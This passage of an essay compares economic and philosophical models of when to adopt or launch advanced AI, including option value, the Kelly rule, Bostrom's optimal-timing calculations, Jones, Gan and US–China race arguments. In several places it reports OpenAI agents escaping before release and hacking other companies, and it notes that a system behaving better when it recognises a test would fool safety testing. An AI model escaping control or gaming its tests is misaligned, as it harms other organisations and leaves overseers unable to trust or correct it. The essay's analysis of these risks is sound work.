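The main reply to them, Gans's *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), develops that possibility by examining how the best speed of adoption depends on how people find out about harms. If they learn mostly from real use, a delay postpones the harms but teaches people little about them in the meantime. In the earlier example, s would be close to zero for a year in which nobody used the system, so waiting would be a mistake. Gans also notes that uncertainty about regulation can discourage innovation. For example, patents on medical implants fell by 35% after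 it became possible that legal liability would be extended.

People seem to learn about AI both from research before release and from use afterward. Researchers can study a model's internal workings without releasing it, but few would discover how teenagers use a chatbot without letting them use it. Learning by use also works much better for harms that people can survive and correct, since nobody would be left to learn from an accident that killed everyone.

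*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models irreversibility and learning together. It assumes that a company knows at least as much as the regulator and is more willing to take risks than society is, and that nobody can scale the technology back down. The best policy is then a cap on how far the company may scale up in each period, which the regulator revises as evidence arrives. This cap gives society the best guaranteed result whatever the company knows or wants, and it is the only policy with that guarantee that the regulator would never have a reason to abandon later.

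They don't say how high the cap should be. They also think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have done no significant harm and scaling them up has taught people a great deal. That is some evidence that the danger in 2023 was small. But in the example with 20 and 100, people who build without waiting come to no harm nine times out of ten, even when waiting was the better choice. And a month after the paper's latest version, agents that had escaped from OpenAI were hacking other companies.

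### Which choices are irreversible

Extinction is the clearest irreversible outcome in the AI debate, but many smaller steps are hard to undo too. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but not one whose weights it has published. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that once schools have adopted chatbots, it may be impossible to remove them even if they turn out to harm learning.

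Business investments can be irreversible too. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) compares option value for wild land with a similar idea in the theory of business investment, where a firm that can't recover its money has a reason to delay. The technology executives leave out this reason when they claim that underinvesting is worse than overinvesting. Pichai partly answers it by pointing out that Google can use its data centres for other things, which makes the investment easier to reverse.

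Deaths during a delay are as permanent as deaths in a catastrophe, but the delay can still leave the choice about AI open, because a government can lift a pause the next year. In the example, the fall from 20 to 18 is the loss from keeping the choice open. It already includes those deaths, so adding them again because they are irreversible would count them twice. For a patient with six months to live, though, a year's delay permanently removes the choice, whatever is discovered later.

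Holding back AI can also be a decision that no one can reverse. A country that pauses may lose a lead it can never regain, and a temporary ban may become entrenched. Gollier and colleagues mention a similar problem in environmental policy. A society that invests heavily in pollution controls can't get the money back if it later learns that the pollution was harmless.

Suppose that waiting a year has a 10% chance of turning into a permanent halt worth 0. The value of waiting falls to 0.9 × (6.2 + 10s), and research must detect the danger at least 27% of the time, up from 18%, to justify waiting. If the chance of a permanent halt is 50%, research must detect the danger 98% of the time. Option value is therefore a reason to choose whichever act is easier to reverse. That is usually a short pause, but it may not be a worldwide ban.

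### Ruin and the Kelly rule

Some losses leave no chance to recover. Gamblers call this ruin, and in 1956 the physicist John Kelly published a rule for avoiding it when making repeated bets.

Suppose a bet has a 75% chance of doubling the stake and a 25% chance of losing it. Someone who starts with $1,000 and stakes everything ten times in a row has about a 6% chance of ending up with $1,024,000 and a 94% chance of ending up with nothing, for an average of about $57,700. Someone who stakes half of their money each time has a lower average, about $9,300, but a median result of about $6,400.

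Under Kelly's rule, a gambler stakes the fraction of their wealth that makes it grow fastest in the long run. For an even-money bet that wins with probability w, that fraction is 2w − 1, or half when w is 75%. The fraction is below 100% for any bet that can lose.

In 2023 Alexander used this rule to explain why someone enthusiastic about technology in general might still oppose rapid AI development. He was replying to *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, a post in which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson explained why he was not fully persuaded that an unaligned AI would wipe everyone out. Alexander agreed that technology is a great bet, because people survive the harmful inventions and go on to invent other things. He argued that a technology that could destroy the world is different because it stakes everything, which Kelly's rule forbids however good the odds.

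The success of earlier inventions is weak evidence that AI is safe, because less was at stake with them. Someone who has won a hundred small bets has likewise learned little about whether to stake their house on the next one.

As an argument for restraint, however, Kelly's rule for sizing bets ignores how likely extinction is. The rule normally adjusts the stake to the odds. For an even-money bet, it recommends staking 96% of one's wealth if the chance of losing is 2%, and almost all of it if the chance is one in a billion. But humanity can't hold part of itself back from a risk of extinction. When the only options are to stake everything or nothing, the rule forbids any risk of ruin, even one in a billion. This is because it maximises the average logarithm of wealth, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. It therefore treats extinction as an infinite loss, with the same consequences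 as in Pascal's wager.

Some readers of Alexander's post also objected that AI is a series of bets rather than a single one, because each new system is a separate project. Kelly's rule would then mean starting small and raising the stakes if the results were good. This works as long as the small bets reveal the dangers of the large ones and somebody stops when the results are bad.

Another objection was that halting AI development also risks ruin, for example in a nuclear war that advanced AI could have prevented. The logarithm then gives both choices a value of minus infinity, so neither Kelly's rule nor maximin can rank them, and the choice depends on which is more likely to end in ruin.

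Suppose again that humanity faces a 0.1% chance of extinction each year from other causes, and that building superintelligence carries a one-time 5% risk of extinction but removes all the other risks. Never building it is then riskier over any period longer than about 51 years. But waiting ten years adds only about one percentage point of risk, so waiting is worthwhile if it lowers the 5% risk to 4%. With these figures, the objection rules out a permanent halt but not a ten-year delay.

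### Whether safety work makes failures worse

People learn from small failures, so preventing them might be dangerous. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, a paper subtitled "A Climb to Armageddon?", compare AI to a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so it would be kinder to refuse and let her break an ankle now. They apply the same reasoning to AI:

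1. A serious AI failure is certain to happen sooner or later.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to be.
3. Safety measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.
5. Therefore, people should not provide the safety measures.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the three philosophers present it as a puzzle about which premise to reject. They also discuss the main replies.

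An optimist can reject the first premise because safety might improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety depends on fallible people and devices, and that near-perfect safety requires precise control while destruction doesn't. Even if safety and danger grew at the same rate on average, danger would sometimes outpace safety, and a brief lapse would do more damage the more powerful AI had become.

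These are reasons to expect failures, but they don't make one certain. If the chance of failure stays at 1% a year, the chance of at least one failure within a century is about 63%, and over a long enough time failure becomes nearly certain. If the chance starts at 1% and halves every year, the total never exceeds 2%. So if safety improves fast enough, there will probably never be a failure, even if safety is never perfect. Nobody has shown that safety will improve that fast or that it can't.

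Others accept that a failure will happen and want to limit the damage, as a safety net would for the climber. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that anyone could contain the damage from a very powerful system, though they concede that some measures, such as handles fixed to the rock, both prevent falls and soften them.

Another reply is that later failures matter too. In their example, a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. Saving the village makes the first successful attack much bigger, but if nobody can save the town or the city, it also saves 2,000 lives. They answer that the town might protect itself after seeing the village destroyed. The arithmetic supports them up to a point, since the attack on the village would save more lives than it took if it made each of the later attacks just 0.5% or so less likely.

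But people might also learn how to prevent the other attacks by preventing the first. The argument against safety work therefore also has to assume that an early disaster would do more to prevent later ones than the safety work would. This assumption is easy to overlook in the analogy of the climber's chalk, because a climber learns nothing about falling from using chalk.

Cappelen and colleagues count as failures only events that kill at least 10,000 people. People can learn from much smaller incidents, such as the escape of OpenAI's agents, which happened at a company that already did safety work. Much of that work provokes misbehaviour in a laboratory, so it produces small failures instead of postponing them. The argument has more force against measures that only suppress the signs of a problem, such as training a model not to say alarming things without changing what it would do.

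It also supports restraint at least as well as it supports abandoning safety. Someone who is sure the climber will fall should tell her to come down. Cappelen and colleagues list bans on some AI research and restrictions on hardware among the policies that might follow.

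## Models of when to build superintelligence

A few researchers have modeled when to launch superintelligence, using the losses from catastrophe and from delay, the probability of catastrophe, and how fast waiting would reduce that probability. Their results range from launching at once to waiting for more than a century. Most of the variation comes from which people the researchers count and how quickly they assume safety research will progress.

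### If everyone who could ever live counts

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom estimated what humanity loses by developing advanced technology late, since stars burn whether or not anyone uses their energy. If each of the roughly 10 trillion stars in our supercluster of galaxies could support 10 billion people, every second of delay in settling them loses more than 10 trillion potential lives.

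Bostrom concluded that someone who wants as much happiness as possible should care about whether humanity ever settles the stars and hardly at all about when, even though this looks like an overwhelming argument for speed. A delay loses only a small part of the future, while an existential catastrophe loses all of it. If humanity could use those stars for a billion years, a one-year delay would lose a billionth of the total. One percentage point of existential risk would lose 1% of it in expectation, as much as a delay of 10 million years.

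The argument supports a delay only if the delay makes the catastrophe less likely, and it doesn't support a permanent halt. It also holds only on the impersonal view.

### If only people alive today count

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks what would be best for people who are already alive. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The patient might die during the operation but will certainly die without treatment, and has to decide whether to wait for a better surgeon. Bostrom rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, because someone who refuses to play roulette stays safe, while people who refuse superintelligence will still die of age and disease.

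His simplest model allows only two choices, launching now or never. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence could hold everyone's chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. The losses, in years of life per person, are:

| | Dangerous: launching now kills everyone | Safe: launching now kills nobody |
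|---|---|---|
| Launch now | a = 40 | 0 |
| Never launch | 0 | b = 1,360 |

The break-even probability is 1,360/1,400, or 97%. Launching raises the average person's life expectancy if the risk is lower than that. If successful AI added only 20 years to people's lives, b would be 20 and the break-even probability would be 33%.

The 97% figure compares launching now with never launching, so it is an argument against a permanent ban and has no bearing on whether to wait five years.

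### How long to wait

Bostrom's next model lets people choose a launch date. Each person has a chance of dying of about 2.5% a year before the launch (m₀ = 1/40) and 0.07% a year after a successful one (m₁ = 1/1,400). The risk of catastrophe starts at p₀, and safety research cuts it by the same percentage every year. Someone's expected remaining years, if the launch comes after t years, are:

**E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁**

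The first part is the time the person can expect to live before the launch. The second is their chance of surviving until then, multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds and by 1,400 years. The rate of safety progress, r, equals −ln(1 − g) if research removes a share g of the remaining risk each year.

The best launch date is the one at which waiting slightly longer would gain nothing. Setting the slope of E(t) to zero puts that date at the first moment when the risk is no higher than **(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)**.

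If research removes 10% of the risk each year, this threshold is 18.6%. At that level of risk, another year of research would lower the risk by about two percentage points, but the person has about a 2% chance of dying during the year and missing a launch that would have succeeded. The two effects cancel, so there is no reason to wait longer.

| Share of the risk removed each year | Launch once the risk is at or below | Wait if the risk is now 5% | 20% | 50% | 95% |
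|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | none | none | none | none |
| 1% | 69% | none | none | none | 31 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

(Bostrom's own table gives 14.3 years where this one has 31. A reader on LessWrong, where he also posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, pointed out the mistake, and his formula confirms the correction.)

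So the option of waiting lowers the acceptable risk from 97% to 18.6%, even if safety progress is fairly slow and only the interests of living people count. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström attacks the paper for sometimes recommending an immediate launch at a 95% risk. The paper does recommend this, but only when waiting would never make AI safer.

The 1,400-year figure matters much less here than in the first model. If people could live for a billion years after a successful launch, the threshold would rise only from 18.6% to 19.2%. As with Bengio's argument, bigger benefits also mean a catastrophe would destroy more.

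Much more depends on how long people expect to live without AI. With safety improving by 10% a year, the formula gives a threshold of 48% for someone with 10 years left and 13% for someone with 60, so no single date suits both. Bostrom notes that giving extra weight to the worst-off would bring the date forward, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from a failed launch, and the old and sick are less able to wait. He also considers the view that a person who has reached about 70 has had a full life and gains little from more years, which would make the best delay significantly longer. He rejects this view on the grounds that people may tire of life at 80 mainly because they are ill and their friends are dead.

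### Impatience, better lives and diminishing returns

Three refinements change these figures. The first is discounting, which gives less weight to years further in the future. At a discount rate of 3% a year, 1,400 years of life are worth about 33 years today, and 40 years are worth about 18. If the choice is to launch now or never, the break-even probability falls from 97% to 44%. With a 20% risk and 10% annual safety progress, the best wait rises from 8 months to 2.6 years. With a 50% risk and only 1% progress, it rises from zero to 29 years.

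Life after a successful launch might be better as well as longer. If it were twice as good, with the same 3% discounting, people facing a 20% risk and 10% progress should launch at once. At a 50% risk, the best wait falls from 11.3 years to 6.7. But even if life after the launch were infinitely good, an immediate launch would be best only if the risk were below 34%, because waiting improves the chance of reaching that life.

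Bostrom's last refinement accounts for the possibility that an extra decade may matter less to someone who already expects to live for centuries. Few people would stake their lives on a coin toss that might double their remaining years. He uses the utility function u(x) = x^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where x is discounted years of life, adjusted for quality, and a higher γ means stronger diminishing returns. He sets γ to 0.26, a typical value from health economics. With discounting and doubled quality of life, the best wait is 1.1 years if the risk starts at 20% and 8.4 years if it starts at 50%. In both cases, the launch comes when the risk has fallen to about 20%.

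A γ of 0.26 represents mild caution. Without discounting or better lives, it lowers the 97% figure only to 93%. If γ were 1 or more, immediate death would have a utility of minus infinity and, as with Kelly's rule, no risk of it would be acceptable.

### A short pause once the system exists

Bostrom separates the time before AGI exists from any pause between building it and releasing it widely, because nobody can launch superintelligence today and safety research may speed up once researchers can study the real system.

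In one of his eight scenarios, AGI is five years away, and research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year until then. Once the system exists, the rate rises to 70% a year for about four months, then falls to 25% for the next year, 10% for the five years after that, and 2% from then on. Research in the first 16 months with the system removes nearly half of the remaining risk, which would have taken about six years at the earlier rate.

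| Risk if AGI were launched today | Best pause after the system exists |
|---|---|
| 1% | none |
| 5% | 1.5 months |
| 20% | 3.6 months |
| 50% | 1.3 years |
| 80% | 3.0 years |
| 95% | 4.5 years |

(These figures include 3% discounting, doubled quality of life and a γ of 0.26.)

If people could also choose how soon to build the system, the best plan at a 20% risk would be to build it immediately and launch it 1.3 years later. Bostrom's motto for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

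That advice relies heavily on safety progress surging once the system exists. Without that surge, there would be no reason to hurry to reach that point. The model also assumes that a system is harmless until it is launched, which is hard to reconcile with the OpenAI agents that escaped before release. If AGI could break out during the pause, building it would carry much of the risk that the model assigns to launching it.

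Somebody also has to be able to pause at the right moment. Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could go wrong. For example, governments might pause too early and be unwilling to pause again, or chips might improve so much during the pause that progress is explosive afterwards. He thinks the least troublesome kind of pause is a short one by the leading developer, because it needs no new authority and ends by itself when a rival catches up.

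The death rate could also change. If medicine without superintelligence gave people a life expectancy of 1,400 years by the time AGI existed, the best pause in this scenario would lengthen from 3.6 months to 1.3 years at a 20% risk, and from 1.3 years to 6.1 years at 50%. One reader complained that the paper treats this possibility as a side case and never estimates how likely it is. The complaint seems fair, since Bostrom says such a breakthrough could justify a much later launch.

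### Letting test results set the date

In the model so far, people know the risk. In another version, they know only that it is one of seven values between 1% and 99%, all equally likely when the system first exists. Researchers run a test each time their work has removed another fifth of the risk. A system with a 30% risk fails a test 30% of the time, so one test reveals little, but a very dangerous system will usually fail several.

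The best plan is then to let the launch date depend on the test results, which is another example of the value of waiting to learn. In the scenario above, the best fixed pause is 1.5 years and leaves an average risk of 15.1%. Responding to tests lengthens the average pause to 3.0 years and cuts the average risk to 11.5%. Under this policy, the average pause is about five months if the system's true risk was 1% at the start, and 5.6 years if it was 99%.

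Testing can also bring the launch forward, because people no longer have to hold back every system for as long as a dangerous one would need. In a scenario where AGI is immediately available, testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2, while the average risk rises from 15.4% to 16.9%.

The model assumes that tests are weak but not misleading, so following its policy would mean launching a system too early if that system behaved better when it recognised a test. Bostrom adds that testing is useful only if the people in charge are willing to change their decision based on the results.

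### How much future generations change the answer

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected to leaving future people out. He compared it to advising someone who doesn't mind killing others as long as they don't die themselves. He argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on a slim hope of immortality.

Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, so its implications are worth knowing. He also pointed out that governments spend far more on the living than on their distant descendants, and often leave those descendants with debts. Habryka answered that almost any politician would still call universal infertility a catastrophe, even if everyone now alive went on to have a happy life.

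Both observations can be true, because people may care about future generations a little. Another reader calculated what happens if people alive today would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of everyone who comes later. With an initial risk of 20% and 10% annual safety progress, the launch moves from 8 months away to 11 years away. People alive today can still expect to live about 1,000 years, and the risk at launch falls from 18.6% to about 6%.

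The table extends the comparison to the impersonal view, with the same starting risk and the same rate of progress.

| Who counts | Risk at launch | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Only people alive today | 18.6% | 8 months |
| People alive today, who give up 10% of their life expectancy for later generations | 6% | 11 years |
| Everyone who could ever live, if other causes carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year | about 1% | 29 years |
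| Everyone who could ever live over a billion years, with no other risks | about 1 in 100 million | 160 years |

The last row shouldn't be taken literally, since nobody knows whether research could keep removing a tenth of the risk every year for 160 years. But a modest concern for grandchildren and their grandchildren is enough to make someone want a much longer delay than Bostrom's 2026 model gives, even if they don't accept the reasoning in *Astronomical Waste*.

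### Preferences, consent and misuse

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, argued that the model ignores much of what living people want. They may want their children to have happy lives, the world not to end, and a world they can understand. Bostrom answered that concern for children favours waiting but concern for elderly parents favours hurrying, so the two may roughly cancel. He added that AI could explain the world to people better than anyone does now. He said the wish for the world not to end belonged in an analysis of existential risk that he had left for later. That is a large omission, because existing people have this wish and so it should count even on a person-affecting view.

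Another reader tested the 97% figure by imagining an offer to kill 97% of humanity, chosen at random, and let the other 3% live for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would be slightly higher than it is today, but nearly everyone would find the offer monstrous. Bostrom's gamble has the same average and is arguably worse, because it has a 97% chance of leaving no survivors.

Bostrom replied that he had never called a 97% risk acceptable. The calculation showed only that life expectancy would rise, and his later models include other considerations. He also thought that deliberately killing people might be wrong in a way that allowing technology to advance is not, and that the lottery's outcomes would be very unequal. These answers are reasonable, but in giving them he concedes that average years of life alone can't settle the question.

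The model also assumes that the worst result is a quick death. One commenter feared that a few powerful people might control superintelligence and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If such servitude were about as bad as a successful launch would be good, *a* would equal *b*, and the break-even probability for the choice between launching now and never launching would fall from 97% to 50%.

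Häggström objects that the paper never mentions consent. He would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone built superintelligence. When Kulveit complained that the patient in the surgery analogy has no say, Bostrom answered that analysing the trade-offs can help inform a choice, whoever makes it. That defends the calculation but not the analogy, because a patient can refuse an operation, while a person who objects to superintelligence would face the same risk as everybody else.

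The last criticism is that people will misuse the paper. Häggström accuses Bostrom of preparing an excuse, so that if readers take the paper as a call to hurry, he can say he was only working out what one view implies. Kulveit expected people to cite it as a vague reason for acceleration. Bostrom conceded that this was plausible and said he had no talent for keeping to a message. The paper states that it supports no particular policy. But it also calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without adding that this holds only if future people don't count, so careless readers would have some excuse for misreading it.

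Häggström worried especially about the paper's effect on Amodei, whom he considered highly motivated to press ahead. But by September 2026, Amodei was calling for AI to improve more slowly. That doesn't support Häggström's worry about Amodei, though we can't infer much from it about how other people will use the paper.

### How much risk extra wealth can justify

The economist Charles Jones focused on income in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). He imagined an AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of extinction each year it runs. Society decides how long to run it, then switches it off and keeps the gains.

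Jones assumed that people value a year of life at about six times what they consume in a year. In the model, running the AI for one more year raises consumption by 10% and puts 1% of life's value at risk. Society should therefore stop running it when the value of a year of life reaches ten times a year's consumption. How soon that happens depends on γ, which now measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as consumption grows.

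| γ | Years to run the AI | Consumption multiplies by | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 2% |

When γ is 2, people who are already comfortable gain little from more money, but each year of life becomes more valuable to them as they get richer. Economists commonly use values from 1 to 3, and the choice within that range can change the acceptable risk more than tenfold.

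When γ is 2, even unlimited consumption would justify a one-time extinction risk of at most 14%, but the limit would rise to 57% if AI also doubled people's lifespans. Jones likewise found that lower mortality greatly raises the risk worth taking. If only people alive today count, the argument for acceleration is therefore much stronger when it rests on medicine than on economic growth.

Jones (2025) then asked how much to spend on reducing the risk. American officials value preventing one death at roughly $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than annual US GDP per person. No programme could be sure of removing the whole risk, but one that removed a tenth of it would be worth $10,000 per person, or a little over 1% of GDP a year for ten years. Jones concluded that spending at least 1% of GDP a year could be justified without counting future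 generations.

This conclusion is compatible with his earlier paper. A society could accept a 4% risk for faster growth and still spend a great deal to reduce that risk to 3%.

### A limit on danger and a limit on delay

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks whether a regulator can promise both that the monthly risk of catastrophe will stay below a ceiling and that AI will arrive no more than a year late.

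Gan takes the starting figures from the AI Futures Project. The project's example covers the 18 months between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that beats top experts at almost everything. In that example, developing AI at full speed through this period carries a 75% chance that humans permanently lose control. The project judged that outside assessors and a government cap on risk could reduce the chance to about 40%.

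Gan assumes that a 12-month pause at the start of the period would achieve the same reduction, then works backwards to find that each month of safety research must remove 8.3% of all later danger. A 75% probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386, because 1 − e^(−1.386) is 0.75. Twelve months of research reduce this to 0.493, and the danger during the pause adds 0.018. The total of 0.511 gives a probability of 40%.

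The fall from 75% to 40% therefore follows from Gan's assumptions and is not evidence that a pause would work. The same pause would leave a risk of about 57% if safety research were half as productive as Gan assumes, and about 17% if it were twice as productive.

On the assumptions most generous to acceleration, which count only the living, a one-year pause needs to remove only 0.76 percentage points of risk to break even. Gan's pause removes 35 points. If the full-speed risk were 5% and research were equally productive, the pause would still remove about 3 points. At a full-speed risk of 1%, it would remove about 0.6 points, slightly too little to break even.

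Keeping both promises is harder. Without safety research, the final model's danger would be about 57 times the ceiling, or roughly 1.6% a month for each of three companies. To reach the ceiling, research would have to halve the danger 5.8 times. Each halving takes 2.9 months with all computing power devoted to safety, so this would take at least 17 of the 30 available months. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan's fitted value, no policy can keep both promises.

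Gan also describes a policy that succeeds if safety research is at least 69% as productive as the fitted estimate. A company spends the first year entirely on safety research, then repeats the development path it would otherwise have followed. Because its computing power has quadrupled, this takes an eighth of its computers instead of half, leaving the rest for more safety research. At 69% of the fitted productivity, the policy leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have received from AI services over five years. At the full fitted productivity, a shorter version needs 7.5 months of initial research, and customers lose 4.1%.

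Gan doesn't say whether an 8% risk is worth taking. A regulator who follows the model can avoid arguing about the exact probability of catastrophe, but has to know how much a month of safety research reduces the danger, which nobody has measured.

Bostrom's model also depends on how fast the risk falls. It usually uses a rate of 10% a year, far slower than Gan's 8.3% a month, or about 64% a year. Starting from a 75% risk, Bostrom's basic formula gives a wait of about 13 years at the slower rate and about 3.4 years at the faster one.

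### Which assumptions matter most

The table changes one assumption at a time. The starting case for Bostrom's waiting time assumes a 20% risk, 10% annual safety progress and no discounting.

| Starting answer | Changed assumption | New answer |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom: launching now beats never launching if the risk is below 97% | Successful AI adds 20 years of life, not 1,360 | 33% |
| | Future years lose 3% of their value annually | 44% |
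| | Failure is as bad as success is good | 50% |
| | Extra years bring diminishing returns (γ = 0.26) | 93% |
| Bostrom: wait 8 months | Future years lose 3% of their value annually | 2.6 years |
| | Research removes 50% of the risk each year | 2.6 years |
| | The risk starts at 50% | 9.4 years |
| | The living give up 10% of their life expectancy for later generations | 11 years |
| | All future people count, with a 0.1% annual risk from other causes | 29 years |
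| Jones: accept a 33% risk of extinction for faster growth | γ is 2 instead of 1 | 4% |
| Gan: a 12-month pause leaves a 40% risk | Safety research is half as productive | 57% |
| | Safety research is twice as productive | 17% |

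## When a rival may build it first

Bostrom's and Jones's models treat humanity as a single decision-maker. In practice several companies and at least two countries are developing frontier AI, and a common reply to any proposal for restraint is that somebody else would carry on:

1. If we slow down, a rival will build superintelligence first.
2. The rival's winning would be far worse than our winning.
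3. So the loss from slowing down is greater than the loss from racing.
4. Therefore, race.

"We" usually means the United States and the rival is usually China, though AI companies reason the same way about one another.

American policy has followed this argument for some time. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). President Trump began his second term in 2025 by rescinding an order that had required AI companies to report on safety. Six months later the White House published a plan titled "Winning the Race" (Arbel and Tokson, *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, 2026). When the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026, Trump replied that the United States was ahead of China, that he wanted to keep it that way,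 and that "whoever wins AI, wins" (TechRadar, *Pacing The Frontier*).

Company leaders make the argument too. In August 2026 Zuckerberg stressed the importance of actions that speed up American innovation and "slow geopolitical rivals". Even Amodei, who wants AI to improve more slowly, rejects a full pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". But two of his colleagues at Anthropic had said in June that the rivalry itself adds to the risk, according to DigiconAsia's *Should the world slow down frontier AI-rivalry amid unpredictable risks?* (2026).

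Chinese officials describe the same race as an American invention. Beijing called the September proposals "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", and Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, said that malicious competition would serve nobody's interests. These statements are weak evidence, since a government that was racing would have reason to deny it. Hajdari (2026) writes in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* that China has spent 2026 closing the gap with American companies, building its own international body for AI governance and betting on open-source models. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Both accounts can be right, because a country can compete hard to sell AI products without trying to build superintelligence first.

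### The break-even condition

The argument compares two losses and leaves out three quantities:

- **Δq**, how much racing lowers the chance that the rival wins and no catastrophe follows
- **L**, how much worse the rival's win would be than ours, as a share of the loss from extinction
- **Δc**, how much racing raises the chance of extinction, whoever wins

Racing lowers the expected loss from a rival's win by Δq × L and raises the expected loss from extinction by Δc. So:

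**Racing is better when Δc < Δq × L.**

Suppose racing cuts the rival's chance of winning by 20 percentage points, and the rival's win would be a tenth as bad as extinction. Then racing is justified only if it adds less than 2 percentage points of extinction risk.

| Racing cuts the rival's chance by | Rival's win, compared with extinction | Racing is justified if it adds less than |
|---|---|---|
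| 20 points | half as bad | 10 points of risk |
| 20 points | a tenth as bad | 2 points |
| 20 points | a hundredth as bad | 0.2 points |
| 5 points | a tenth as bad | 0.5 points |

The first premise, that the rival "will" build it if we slow down, implies that Δq is close to 100 points. The rival would have to be almost certain to lose if we race and almost certain to win if we don't. For modest safety rules, Δq is probably small. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Alexander started from a tenfold American lead in computing power and estimated that the concrete demands of safety advocates would affect the race by perhaps 1% or 2%. If that meant raising China's chance of winning by 2 points, and a Chinese win were a tenth as bad as extinction, the rules would be worth having as long as they cut extinction risk by more than 0.2 points. A long halt by one side would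 change the odds of winning far more.

Slowing down may also slow the rival. The newsletter essay *America First* gives a simplified view of the industry, in which American companies advance the frontier and Chinese companies train their models on the Americans' output. If so, Chinese companies may be racing to keep up, but they would have less to copy if the Americans stopped. This would lower Δq, though it is unclear what a company would do once it had caught up and had nobody left to copy.

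The second premise depends on what kind of technology AI is. *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, also by Alexander, gives the example of electricity. Edison got rich, but the balance of power stayed much the same, and today every developed country has electricity. If AI is like that, L is tiny and there is little reason to race. L is large if the winner could dominate everyone else, but the builders of an AI that powerful could also lose control of it. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions that would motivate the United States to race also imply that the race is extremely dangerous. An advocate of racing who argues for a larger L by describing a more powerful AI therefore also has to say what happens to Δc.

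Rendall and colleagues warn that, besides the risk of extinction by AI, a race could start a war. It would encourage countries to automate nuclear decisions and make it hard to tell who was ahead, and a government that feared losing its nuclear deterrent might be quick to attack in a crisis. If racing raised the chance of war by 2 percentage points, and the war would be a quarter as bad as extinction, that would use up half a point of the 2 points in the first example.

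The best case for racing also assumes that we are more careful than the rival. Suppose that if we slow down, each side has an even chance of winning, and that the rival's AI would carry a 30% risk of extinction and ours 10%. The overall risk is then 20%. If racing cuts the rival's chance of winning to 30%, the overall risk falls to 16%, before counting any risk added by haste. With L still at a tenth, racing is justified as long as haste adds less than about 5.6 points to the risk from each side's AI. If both sides' AI would carry the same 20% risk, that limit falls to about 1.6 points. Anyone who makes this argument therefore needs evidence that their side is more careful, and the rival may believe the same about itself.

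### The missile gap

The first premise proved false in one Cold War case. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, American intelligence predicted that the Soviets could have as many as 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. Politicians and journalists warned of a "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. The argument was again that the United States might lose a nuclear war if it built too few missiles but would only waste some money if it built too many.

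Spy satellites soon showed that the Soviet Union had hardly started. In September 1961 American intelligence cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was about four, fewer than the United States had.

The losses in the argument may have been about right, but nobody had established how likely it was that the Soviet Union was building missiles as fast as it could. Its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had boasted that it was, partly to hide Soviet weakness. The highest estimates came from the US Air Force, which wanted more missiles.

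The United States deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles anyway. The Soviet Union, which had seen how far behind it was, expanded its own force during the 1960s. By about 1970 it had more intercontinental missiles than the Americans, and the race that Kennedy had described in 1960 was much more real. The American build-up was not the only cause, because Soviet leaders had other reasons to build, including their humiliation in the Cuban missile crisis.

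Governments also underestimate their rivals. The CIA thought the first Soviet atomic bomb would most likely come in 1953, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. The missile gap shows that a government can spend years relying on an asymmetric-loss argument without checking whether the rival is racing, and that checking may be very valuable. Because estimates can be wrong in either direction, it doesn't show that fears about China are exaggerated. AI is harder to check than missiles because satellites can photograph a data centre but not what its chips are computing.

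### A rival's choice is not a state

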